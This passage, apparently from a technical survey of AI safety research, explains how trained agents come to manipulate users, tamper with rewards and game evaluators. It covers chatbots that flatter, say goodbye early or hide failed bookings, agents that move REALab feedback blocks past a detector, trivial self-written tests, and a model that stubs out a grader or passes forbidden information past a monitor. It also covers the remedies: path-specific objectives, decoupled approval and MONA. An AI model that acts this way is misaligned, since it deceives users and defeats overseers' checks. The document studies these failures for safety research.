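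Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on the reactions of real users. People who use Meta's AI chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a reply, and they do so for about 0.1% of replies. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on predicted Love reactions. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users:

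| Weight on Love reactions | Change in rate of Love reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye on every turn, for example to a user typing gibberish. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one. The end of the conversation explains both the goodbye and the heart. Saying goodbye early is therefore the same kind of specification gaming as padding an answer.

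The other change was a more cheerful tone, which is harder to classify. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot may have become better company, or it may have learned to put people in the mood to give love reactions, and we can't tell which from the number of reactions alone.

During training, the chatbot earned reward for predicted reactions rather than live ones, but these predictions can still reflect the path $A \to H \to F$, as the recommender's predicted clicks can. If a flattering reply put the original users in a good mood and so improved their feedback, the reward model learned to score such replies higher.

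### Helpers and interpreters

*Scalable oversight* is a family of proposals for helping people judge work that they would struggle to judge alone. A second AI system might point out that a convincing summary misses the main point, or warn that the first system is trying to manipulate the rater. Call this advice $C$. The new path is

$$A \to C \to F,$$

and the old path through the person remains. Ward and colleagues conclude that the agent keeps its incentive to influence the person and gains an incentive to deceive the helper.

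The same is true of debate, a proposal in which two systems argue for different answers and the one that convinces the user receives the reward. In the diagram in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks*, each system's statements affect its reward only through the user's judgement, so each system gains by swaying the user, whether or not its answer is right. But each also gains by exposing flaws in the other's case, which protects the user.

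Interpretability tools examine the computations inside a network, so a rater could mark a system down for planning to deceive. But if an interpretation $I$ of the network's internals $N$ affects the feedback, the graph contains the path $N \to I \to F$. Training could then favour internals that the tool misreads. This conclusion requires treating the internals as a decision. Ward and colleagues argue that they are one, because retraining the system under different feedback would change its internals. (A later section explains the test behind this argument.)

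A helper may still weaken the incentive enough to change what the agent does, though the graph can't show this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rater gives an honest summary 0.6 and a misleading one 0.8. A helper exposes the misleading summary with probability $q$, in which case the rater gives it 0. Misleading the rater then pays only if

$$0.8(1-q) > 0.6,$$

which means that $q$ must be below 0.25. A helper that catches half of all misleading summaries cuts their average rating to 0.4, and the agent does better by being honest. If the agent finds a way of writing that reduces the helper's success rate to 20%, the average rises to 0.64 and misleading the rater pays again.

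Williams and colleagues found some evidence of both effects. They used GPT-4o-mini to filter out training conversations that looked harmful. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to discourage users from travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather, and the judge was less likely to flag this behaviour. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training was less effective. Even when such data made up 75% of the total, much of the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting remained, although the chatbot did better on safety benchmarks.

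Williams and colleagues also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, although such reasoning had played no part in training. A rater who relied on it could be misled even if the agent never had an incentive to produce misleading reasoning. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

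The helper may be an agent too, and Ward and colleagues warn that it and the system it criticises might both do better by cooperating to manipulate the human. This could happen even if each cares only about its immediate reward, provided that the helper chooses its whole policy by considering how that policy will shape the other system's training. Functional decision theory, which evaluates a choice as the output of a general decision procedure, could lead an agent to reason this way.

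### Penalising influence

Another approach is to penalise the agent for changing the person. An *impact measure* compares the person's actual state $H$ with the state $\tilde H$ that they would have been in under some baseline, such as the agent doing nothing. In a simple version, the agent maximises

$$F - \lambda\, d(H,\tilde H),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two states and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

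In the recommender example, the polarising post gets a click rate of 0.70 from the user it has polarised, and the apolitical post gets 0.50 from a user who stays neutral. If neutral is the baseline and polarisation counts as a distance of 1, any $\lambda$ above 0.20 makes the apolitical post the better choice.

The penalty gives the person's state a second route to the agent's utility, so the control incentive remains. The penalty can also reward the agent for keeping the user ignorant. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.3, the baseline is the user's opinion at the start, and a friend has sent the user a well-argued article that will change their mind. If the recommender shows the apolitical post, the user goes on to read the article, and the recommender scores $0.50 - 0.30 = 0.20$. A distracting post that gets only 0.40 but keeps the user from reading the article incurs no penalty, so the recommender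 scores higher by showing it.

A different baseline solves only part of the problem. If the baseline is what would have happened without the recommender, the recommender is not penalized for the friend's article. But it still loses reward whenever one of its own posts gives the user a new interest, and it could gain by steering the user back to the old ones.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, worked out how a designer might estimate how a recommender would shift users' preferences before releasing it. They trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen. The model infers each user's current preferences and uses them to predict the next choice. It can also simulate how those preferences would change under an undeployed recommender. The designer has to specify how preferences lead to choices,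 but the model learns how preferences change.

They used two baselines. One was the user's initial preferences, $u_0$. The other was the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that showed random items, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$, as a rough stand-in for how tastes change naturally. If $x_t$ is the item that the user chooses and $u_t$ their actual preferences, the penalised recommender maximises the expected value of

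$$\sum_t \left( x_t \cdot u_t + x_t \cdot u_0 + x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{rnd}} \right).$$

The first term is ordinary engagement. The other two measure how much the user would have valued the same items with their initial or "natural" preferences. In a simulation with known preferences, the recommenders scored as follows:

| Recommender | By actual preferences | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences | Sum |
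|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Ordinary, maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Penalised, maximises immediate score | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Penalised, maximises long-term score | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users towards preferences that were easy to satisfy. What users ended up choosing had no value when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%.

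Carroll and colleagues then trained the long-term recommenders entirely on simulated users from the learned model. The penalised recommender still scored far better when judged by the true preferences (15.52 against 3.36 for the ordinary one). The learned model ranked the two correctly, but it estimated the ordinary recommender's score at 7.17, more than twice the true value, and so badly underestimated the harm that recommender did. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulated users so that a recommender could gain by changing their preferences, so the results don't measure how often real recommenders do this. They warn that a system which simply maximised the score by initial preferences would act to keep people's preferences as they are.

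### Ignoring influence

A path-specific objective removes the incentive to change the person without adding an incentive to preserve them. Ward and colleagues say that an agent with an impact measure tries not to influence people, while an agent with a path-specific objective simply doesn't try to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had already drawn this distinction in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They often prefer the second kind of agent, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

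Farquhar and colleagues derive the objective by dividing the world into delicate state $Z$, such as a user's preferences, and everything else, $S$. The agent's action $A$ can affect $Z$ directly or through $S$, and both can affect reward. The designer then takes three steps:

1. Cut the arrows into the delicate state from the action and from the rest of the world, so that no path leads from $A$ to $Z$.
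2. Choose a default action $\bar a$ and work out $Z_{\bar a}$, the values that the delicate state would take if the agent chose it.
3. Use those values wherever something depends on $Z$, let all the other effects of the action occur as usual, and choose the action $a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathcal{U}_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\right].$$

The formal definition subtracts the utility of the default action, which gives the part of the action's effect that travels along the remaining paths. The same amount is subtracted for every action, so the best action stays the same. An agent that maximises this quantity behaves like an ordinary agent in the graph without the cut arrows. Since that graph has no path from the action to the delicate state, the agent has no control incentive on that state.

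A similar idea applies to systems that make predictions. A trusted system that earns reward for accuracy could predict that a company's shares will soon be worthless, cause a panic and turn out to be right. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* describes a remedy called a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns reward for how accurate its answer would have been if nobody had read it, so readers' reactions cannot increase its reward.

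The choice of default can decide what the agent does. With the click rates from the recommender example, the path-specific objective gives:

| Default post | Opinion used in the calculation | Apolitical post | Polarising post | Post shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apolitical | neutral | 0.50 | 0.40 | apolitical |
| Polarising | polarised | 0.45 | 0.70 | polarising |

Neither recommender has a control incentive on the user's opinion. But the second still polarises a neutral user, because its objective treats the user as polarised whatever the recommender shows. A company that used its existing recommender as the default could preserve the behaviour it wanted to remove.

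Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default. The most principled is to simulate how the delicate state would develop under a policy that the designers trust. If they can't simulate this, they can use a rule for how the state usually develops. The simplest option is to hold the state at its current value, which makes sense if they expect little change. In each case, the agent's action must not affect the default values, or the incentive will return.

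A small game shows how a path-specific objective works. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is worth 1 because the ice cream will have mostly melted by the time the agent arrives. The short route is worth 10, but a person is standing in the way, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person would stay put even if pushed, so it takes the long route.

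The agent still responds to where the person actually is. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short route. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that acts at random 10% of the time and so sometimes pushes the person in by accident. It earned an average reward of 1.43. If the designers would in fact deduct 11 points for a push, it averages 0.9 and the ordinary agent scores −1. But the agent has no reason to pull the person out of the water. An impact measure that uses the person's original position as its baseline could give it one.

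*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, 2023) applies path-specific objectives to two simple games, removing the paths that reward deception. It also tests *shielding*, in which a monitor checks the agent's policy and substitutes a safe one if the policy fails the check.

### The recommender experiments

Before path-specific objectives, some designers relied on short-sighted learning to keep recommenders from exploiting their influence on users. Krueger and colleagues showed that a change in the training method can remove this protection. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learning algorithm would still not learn it.

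In one test, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains the agent half a point now but loses it a full point at the next step. An agent trained to maximise only its current reward should always defect, and with simple training it did. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many agents now learned to cooperate, although their reward still covered only the current step. Population-based training selected learners whose earlier moves happened to raise their later rewards.

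The same thing can happen with a recommender that learns only from its current predictions. In Krueger and colleagues' simulation of drifting user preferences, population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that less accurate ones hadn't learned to exploit their influence. In most runs, a single type of user came to dominate the service within a few hundred steps.

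As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that another learner benefits from its influence. This worked well in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the recommender simulation. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the simulation, context swapping at first reduced the drift in preferences because it slowed learning. Later it increased the drift because it made the recommenders more accurate.

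Farquhar and colleagues applied their own method to the step that selects the best recommenders. They scored each recommender by the clicks it would get from users with default preferences, rather than from users whose preferences it had already changed. The defaults were the users' initial preferences, the preferences that random recommendations would have produced, or preferences that followed a simple rule. Over 100 runs of 2,000 steps each, all three versions reduced the drift by similar amounts, though the one based on random recommendations reduced it slightly more. Training took less than 15% longer. User loyalty, which the researchers had not classed as delicate, changed as much as before.

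These experiments show that the method can remove an incentive in a simulation where the researchers specified every causal effect. A designer working with real people has to find out what those effects are.

### Estimating the effects

Experiments can measure the required effects within a single step, but generally not over several. For example, today's post might make a user visit the service more often. More visits bring more clicks, but they also change the user's tastes, which affect later clicks. A path-specific objective that treats tastes as delicate must count the first effect and ignore the second. Calculating it requires knowing how often the user would click if they visited as often as the actual post makes them, but had the tastes they would have had after seeing the default post and visiting less. No experiment can measure this, because it would have to put the same user in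 both situations.

In a simulation, the designer can run the same user twice with the same random events and combine the results. Farquhar and colleagues note that outside a simulation, the designer must make further assumptions about how the two situations are related, or accept approximations. They describe the user models of Carroll and colleagues as promising progress, but the overestimated score of 7.17 shows how wrong such a model can be about a recommender that manipulates its users. The designer must also decide which variables to distinguish and find a way to observe them, which is difficult for beliefs.

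Even with perfect estimates, path-specific objectives leave side effects, and they are safe only if the delicate state is stable. Ward and colleagues say, for example, that these objectives don't prevent echo chambers. They suggest combining the objectives with other methods, but warn that adding an impact measure would bring back some of the bad incentives.

For chatbots, a good default could remove some of the behaviour that Williams and colleagues observed. If the booking assistant's reward came from a user who had already received an honest report of the error, claiming success would no longer deceive anyone and would probably earn a poor rating. The therapy setting is harder because those users wanted encouragement before the chatbot said anything, so holding their preferences at the default values would not remove the reward for encouraging them. A tutor is supposed to change what a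 student believes, so treating all beliefs as delicate would remove its incentive to teach.

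## Approval and short horizons

Path-specific objectives require a model of how people would have turned out if the agent had behaved differently. Designers can do without this model by changing which feedback is used to reinforce each action. The agent can still influence its feedback, but training no longer reinforces actions for having that influence.

### Why an agent cannot correct its own corrupted rewards

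Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. They model such cases with a *corrupt-reward Markov decision process*, an ordinary Markov decision process with an added corruption function $C$. If the intended reward in state $s$ is $\dot R(s)$, the agent observes

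$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

In most of the house, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. In the shower, it turns every reward into 1.

Even if the robot suspects that the shower reward is corrupt, its data fit equally well with a house in which the shower reward is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove that no agent can do well in every world if every combination of intended rewards and corruption is possible. For any world with rewards between 0 and 1, there is a second in which every intended reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't distinguish the two worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its intended rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. Any agent's worst-case loss, compared with the best policy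 for its world, is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

Stronger assumptions do not necessarily help. Suppose the agent can move freely between ten risky states, at least half of them have an intended reward of 0.5 or more, and at most two are corrupt. The agent can still settle in a state with an intended reward of 0.1 when another state has an intended reward of 1. This can happen even if the agent treats the observed reward only as evidence about the intended one, because it goes to the state that looks best on the evidence and observes nothing there that contradicts its choice.

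The difficulty is that each state is *self-observing*, meaning that the agent learns a state's reward only by visiting it, when any corruption in that state already affects the reward it observes. If the robot could learn about the shower from the kitchen, the short circuit could not affect the report.

Everitt and colleagues call learning from such reports *decoupled reinforcement learning*. Suppose there are two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The intended rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. In each state, a decoupled agent receives reports on the rewards of both. If both sets of reports give 0 and 1, these must be the intended rewards, because otherwise both states would have to be corrupt.

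More generally, if at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's intended reward from a report received in a state known to be safe, or from reports received in more than $2q$ different states, since most of those must be right. This works for a faulty sensor whose errors depend on where the agent is, but not for a supervisor with a consistent bias, who gives the same wrong report everywhere.

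### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to single actions. Its agents learn from *approval*, a supervisor's rating of how desirable an action is, including its long-term consequences. Because the rating already accounts for those consequences, the agent only has to maximise approval at each step.

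Approval alone does not remove the incentive to tamper. If pressing a button adds 10 to the agent's ratings, the rating for pressing the button includes the extra 10. The supervisor could prevent this by rating each proposed action before the agent performs it, but someone would then have to be available at every step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait:

1. The agent draws an action $a$ from its policy and performs it.
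2. It independently draws another action $k$, called the *query*, from the same policy and asks the supervisor to rate it.
3. Training updates the policy as if the agent had performed $k$ and received that rating.

Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the supervisor's actual rating of the query, and let $c_{s'}$ be the amount that the state $s'$, which results from $a$, adds to any rating. The agent receives $\delta(s,k)+c_{s'}$. A policy-gradient algorithm multiplies this number by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)$, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make $k$ more likely. Since $a$ and $k$ are independent, the expected update is

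$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the possible queries add up to 1:

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)=\nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k\mid s)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The corruption therefore disappears from the expected update, which is the same as it would be without tampering. Individual updates are still noisier.

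Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. The supervisor rates the desired action 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. If the agent chooses each action half the time, the average ratings are:

| Training method | Desired action | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval | 6 | 5 |

With decoupling, the agent tampers in half of all cases, whichever action it asks about. Both averages therefore rise by 5, and the desired action keeps its lead of 1. Uesato and colleagues ran this example 100 times from random starting values. Decoupled policy gradients favoured the desired action more than 80% of the time in 95 runs, while ordinary approval did so in none.

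### When decoupling fails

The proof assumes that tampering changes the rating of every query by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. A *self-aggrandising* action violates it by raising its own rating. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that being persuaded is good for them.

Suppose, in the two-action example, tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering. The desired action now has an average rating of 1. Tampering has an average rating of 10 times the probability that the agent has just tampered, so training favours the desired action only while this probability is below 10%. Decoupling may therefore still work if the agent rarely tampers to begin with. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a weaker guarantee of this kind may be possible.

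Decoupling can also fail when the assumption holds. The second algorithm is a version of Q-learning, in which the policy is a common cause of the action and the query. When the policy favours tampering, the agent is more likely both to tamper and to ask about tampering. The two choices are independent at any one step but correlated over training, so queries about tampering tend to get inflated ratings. A diagram of one step would not show this, because no directed path leads from the query to the corruption.

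The remedy is to make smaller updates for queries that the policy makes often. With this correction, Q-learning favoured the desired action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 runs without it.

### The REALab experiments

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) is a simulated 3D world in which agents can physically interfere with their feedback. The distance along one axis between two blocks on the floor encodes the number the agent receives. The agent can push the blocks or carry them away. Moving one block distorts only the next reading, while moving the other distorts all later readings.

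Uesato and colleagues trained neural-network agents to collect apples in this world. Small apples are worth 1. A large apple worth 10 is behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first. A neural network trained on the intended rewards played the supervisor and did nothing to discourage tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the number the agent received ever differed from the number sent by more than 10. The main results, averaged over two training runs per agent, were:

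| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

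Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback working, and recommend comparing each agent with a baseline. The agent in the last row received its rewards directly, so it had nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks, yet it did so in 6% of episodes. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched this rate.

Most of the improvement, however, came from approval and the one-step horizon. These reduced tampering from 78% to 26% or 18% without decoupling. The approval agents did not look for the blocks, but they picked one up if they came across it while collecting apples. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

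Relying on a penalty is dangerous because the agent can learn to evade the detector. When Uesato and colleagues tested the detector on an ordinary agent it had not seen before, it caught every episode with tampering. But the agent trained against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off in 46% of episodes.

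These agents trained for about 100 million steps, with a rating at every step. People could not supply that many ratings. Each rating would also be harder for a person to give than for the network, because the person would have to judge actions that the agent never performed and whose results nobody saw.

### Single-step and multi-step reward hacking

*MONA* distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In *single-step* reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when one of the apple-collecting agents grabs a block within reach. In *multi-step* reward hacking, the high reward depends on at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone, as when an agent crosses the room to reach the blocks and then moves them.

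Multi-step hacking can be harder to detect because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones. Training may also produce plans that no human understands. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Go has a perfectly specified reward, so a plan that wins is good even if no one understands it. If the reward might be wrong, an overseer who doesn't understand a high-scoring plan can't tell whether it is good or a hack.

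MONA stands for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. Instead of the total expected reward, MONA maximises

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but it gets credit for a preparatory step only if the overseer expects that step to help.

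In the small Markov decision process with two actions, the first action now has only two utilities, the immediate reward $R^I_2$ and the approval $R^A_2$. The relevant paths are

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R^I_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1 \to S_2 \to R^A_2.$$

The first action has a control incentive on $S_2$, $R^I_2$ and $R^A_2$ by the graphical criterion. It still affects later events along the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$, but $R_3$ is no longer one of the first action's utilities and has none of them downstream, so the action has no control incentive on $S_3$ or $R_3$. Theorem 3.1 of *MONA* states this result for episodes of any length.

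The theorem leaves an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making an action look more useful than it is. It also does not guarantee that a trained model will never carry out a multi-step hack. The model might take the first step for some other reason, or have goals it learned elsewhere in training.

### Writing tests and blocking a camera

*MONA* tested its method on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, that wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length.

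Ordinary training and MONA used the same scores, but only ordinary training counted the code's score towards the decision about which tests to write. Under MONA, that decision was rewarded only with the tests' own score, which served as the approval. The researchers trained the model ten times with each method. They told it to be a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

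After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model was writing the same trivial test ten times. When a problem asked the model to sort a list, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the code returned its input unchanged. Later in training, the code returned a constant. The ordinary model earned more observed reward than the MONA model but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model wrote more varied tests, and its code sorted the list.

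Under MONA, a trivial test and a thorough one received the same score if both were correct, so the model gained nothing by covering less of the problem but was not rewarded for covering more. If the scorer had given trivial tests higher scores, writing them would have been a single-step hack, and MONA would have reinforced it.

The second experiment used a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each step. It can nearly double its reward by using one box to block the camera's view, pushing the other into the hole, and then pushing in the first.

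The researchers based approval on each state's value under a policy that did the task as intended. They then varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With accurate approval, a one-step agent pushed in one box and stopped, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the horizon could be longer before hacking appeared.

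The researchers also trained neural networks on this task, ten times with each method. On average, agents trained with MONA learned the intended behaviour, while those trained the ordinary way learned to block the camera. To check whether MONA had succeeded only because its agents never discovered the hack, the researchers started it from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agents unlearned the blocking in about the time it took to learn the task from scratch, which suggests that MONA removed the incentive to block as well as steering exploration. But the approval came from a program that could already do the task properly, so the experiment provides little evidence about human overseers.

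In a third experiment, on loan applications, a language model trained the ordinary way learned to pass forbidden information from one step to the next without alerting a monitor, while one trained with MONA did not.

### Approval based on outcomes

A designer might try to improve the overseer's forecasts by checking what actually happens after each action. In the causal diagram, this adds an arrow from the later state to the approval, and so creates the path

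$$A_1 \to S_2 \to S_3 \to R^A_2.$$

The first action then has a control incentive on the later state again. In a test of this, a second model, which was not being trained, finished the task after the agent's first step, and its score became the approval for that step. The agent soon learned to steer the second model, and multi-step hacking returned even though the agent was still optimising only one step ahead.

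*MONA* describes a range of ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer decides on approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | The agent is limited to plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The overseer may misjudge a single step |
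| Asks better forecasters, such as a prediction market | The forecasters may foresee a successful hack and rate it highly |
| Finishes the task and uses the resulting reward | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | The agent may learn any hack that works in the simulation |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

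More accurate forecasts are not always safer. In the test-writing task, a trader in a prediction market might notice that trivial tests lead to high scores. An overseer who relied on the market would then approve of trivial tests without knowing why traders rated them highly. The forecast has to be about how useful the tests are for the intended task, not the reward the agent will eventually observe.

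### What the safety costs

An agent trained with MONA will usually get less observed reward than one trained over the full horizon. Some of the lost reward would have come from hacks, and some from good plans that the overseer could not foresee. AlphaGo's surprising move would have been hard to learn under MONA, because an expert overseer would probably have given it low approval.

The agent can still outperform its overseer. *MONA* proves that if the approval equals the value that an expert policy would obtain after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The agent compares the available actions by how well the expert would do after each one, and it may find a better action than the expert would have chosen. This guarantee applies to the specified reward, so if that reward is flawed, an agent that earns more of it may not do the task better.

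MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the test-writing task, the model could have written code that recognised each test and returned the stored answer. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge. Uesato and colleagues raise a similar concern about agents that choose high-level actions, since one instruction to a lower-level controller could set off a long sequence of actions that ends in tampering.

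Shorter steps or a shorter horizon usually make the agent less capable. A designer can compromise by letting the agent optimise several steps ahead and using approval for everything after that, but this allows hacks that fit within the longer horizon. A longer horizon also does not always improve performance. In one of the paper's examples, a one-step agent earns 91 and a two-step agent earns −91, because the path that looks better over two steps leads to a bad result at the third.

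The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They expected developers to be able to detect and correct most reward hacking in those systems, and advised improving monitoring first. But they warned against using ordinary reinforcement learning to train a model on a monitor's outputs, because this can teach the model to evade the monitor, as happened with the REALab detector. They compared this to using a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria.

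Decoupled approval could prevent some of the tampering that MONA's short horizon does not. REALab's approval agents also optimised one step at a time, and they still tampered when a block was within reach. Decoupled approval removed most of that incentive by having the supervisor rate an independently drawn query. But the supervisor has to read the query to rate it, so a misleading description can still raise its own rating, even with a short horizon and independent sampling.

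## When the diagram misidentifies the agent or omits a path

*MONA* uses a causal diagram to prove that an action has no control incentive on later states. The proof applies to a real system only if the diagram contains every path from the action to its reward and the node drawn as a decision is the one that training adjusts. A designer can get either wrong before training begins. Even if the diagram is right, the agent may not know about the paths in it.

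### Missing and misdrawn arrows

Two diagrams can fit the same data and disagree about an incentive. Everitt and colleagues give an abstract pair of this kind in an appendix to *Agent Incentives*. For a concrete version, suppose an agent decides whether to edit a file ($D$), the file changes exactly when it does ($X$), and the score ($U$) is 1 after an edit and 0 otherwise:

| | Score depends on the file | Score depends directly on the decision |
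|---|---|---|
| Arrows | $D \to X \to U$ | $D \to X$ and $D \to U$ |
| Data if the agent edits 30% of the time | file changed and score 1 in 30% of cases | the same |
| Score if someone restores the file after an edit | 0 | 1 |
| Control incentive on the file | yes | no |

However often the agent edits the file, both diagrams predict the same observations. Only an intervention on the file can show which is right.

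A reversed arrow can also hide an incentive. Suppose a light copies the position of a shutdown switch, and the agent sees only the light. The correct path, switch → light → decision, allows a response incentive on the switch. If the modeller reverses the first arrow, the diagram is still consistent with the switch and light always matching, but it has no directed path from the switch to the decision, so it rules out that incentive.

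Omitting a path is the more dangerous mistake. The designer of a coding test might draw one arrow from the agent's program to the score and another from the grader to the score. No path leads from the program to the grader, so the diagram rules out a control incentive on the grader. But if the program runs on the same file system that holds the grader, it can overwrite the grader, much as o3 replaced a grading function with a stub. The real system contains the path program → grader → score, so the designer can't rely on the diagram to rule out the incentive. An unnecessary arrow would only have led to an unnecessary check.

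Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing the causal relationships, but say that many of these follow from the design of the agent and its objective. That is true of a reward formula, but a shared file system is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the objective.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple experimental procedure that can help find arrows. To test for an arrow from $W$ to $V$, the experimenter fixes every other variable, changes $W$ and checks whether $V$ changes. An arrow exists if $V$ changes under at least one setting of the other variables. With ten yes-or-no variables, testing for one arrow can require checking 256 settings. Programs can vary in far more ways, and a designer who tested thousands of honest ones would never see the grader change.

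### Testing whether a variable is a decision

Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different consequences. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

*Mechanism nodes* make this precise. Each ordinary variable $V$ gets a mechanism node $\tilde V$, representing how $V$ depends on its parents. For a decision, the mechanism is the agent's rule for choosing.

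In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right ($D$). The floor is icy, so its final position ($X$) is the one it chose only 75% of the time, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore finds the cheese ($U$) with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$, and going left with probability 0.30. These probabilities swap, and the mouse should go left, if either the cheese is on the left 90% of the time or the mouse slips 75% of the time. Arrows therefore run from both $\tilde U$ and $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$.

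The experimenter has to make such changes in every episode so that the mouse can learn about them. A change made in only one episode, after the mouse has learned its rule, would not affect that rule.

To find out which variable is the decision and which the utility, the experimenter does three things:

1. Change the mechanism of a variable $W$ and check whether the mechanism of $V$ responds.
2. Cut off the effects of $W$ on other variables and try again. If $V$ still responds, $W$ matters for its own sake.
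3. Cut off the effects of $V$ and try again. If the response disappears, $V$ was responding because of its consequences.

If $V$ and $W$ pass all three checks, $V$ is a decision and $W$ is a utility. The mouse's choice and the cheese pass all three. The mouse's position fails the second check because it is only a means to the cheese. If position no longer affected whether the mouse got the cheese, the mouse would ignore the ice.

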